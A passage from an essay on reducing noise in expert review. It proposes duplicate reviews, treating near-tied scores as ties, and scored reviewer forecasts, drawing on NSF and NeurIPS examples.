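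An organisation should also have a second group judge a random sample of its cases, without telling either group which cases are duplicated. If NSF duplicated 1% of its proposals, or about 400 a year, it would need about 1,900 extra reviews, 1% more than it collects now. It could then estimate its rate of disagreement with a margin of error of about four percentage points. NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, so the experiment could only help the authors. If NSF did the same, it would make roughly 40 more awards a year on top of 11,000.

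When two cases are nearly tied, the organisation should treat them as tied. How close they must be depends on how noisy the scores are, which is one reason to measure the noise. For the 1981 physicists, a gap of less than about 5 points between two averages was no reason to prefer one proposal to the other. The funder can then decide on a basis it is willing to state openly, such as cost, the balance of topics or a draw. Asking the experts which cases are close isn't enough. At NeurIPS, chairs could mark decisions that might go the other way, but counting the marked near misses as agreement lowered the rate of inconsistent decisions only from 23.0% to 16.0%.

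Finally, experts should make some forecasts that can be checked. A reviewer could give the probability that a clinical trial will recruit 200 patients within 18 months, or that a new instrument will reach a stated precision by the end of the grant. The funder could score the forecasts, tell reviewers how they did and, after enough forecasts, give more weight to the more accurate reviewers. This would provide the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. It would work only for projects that go ahead, and the easiest questions to score are not always the most important, since a trial can recruit every patient on time and still discover nothing of interest. But the funder would learn whether its reviewers can predict the things they are most likely to know about.
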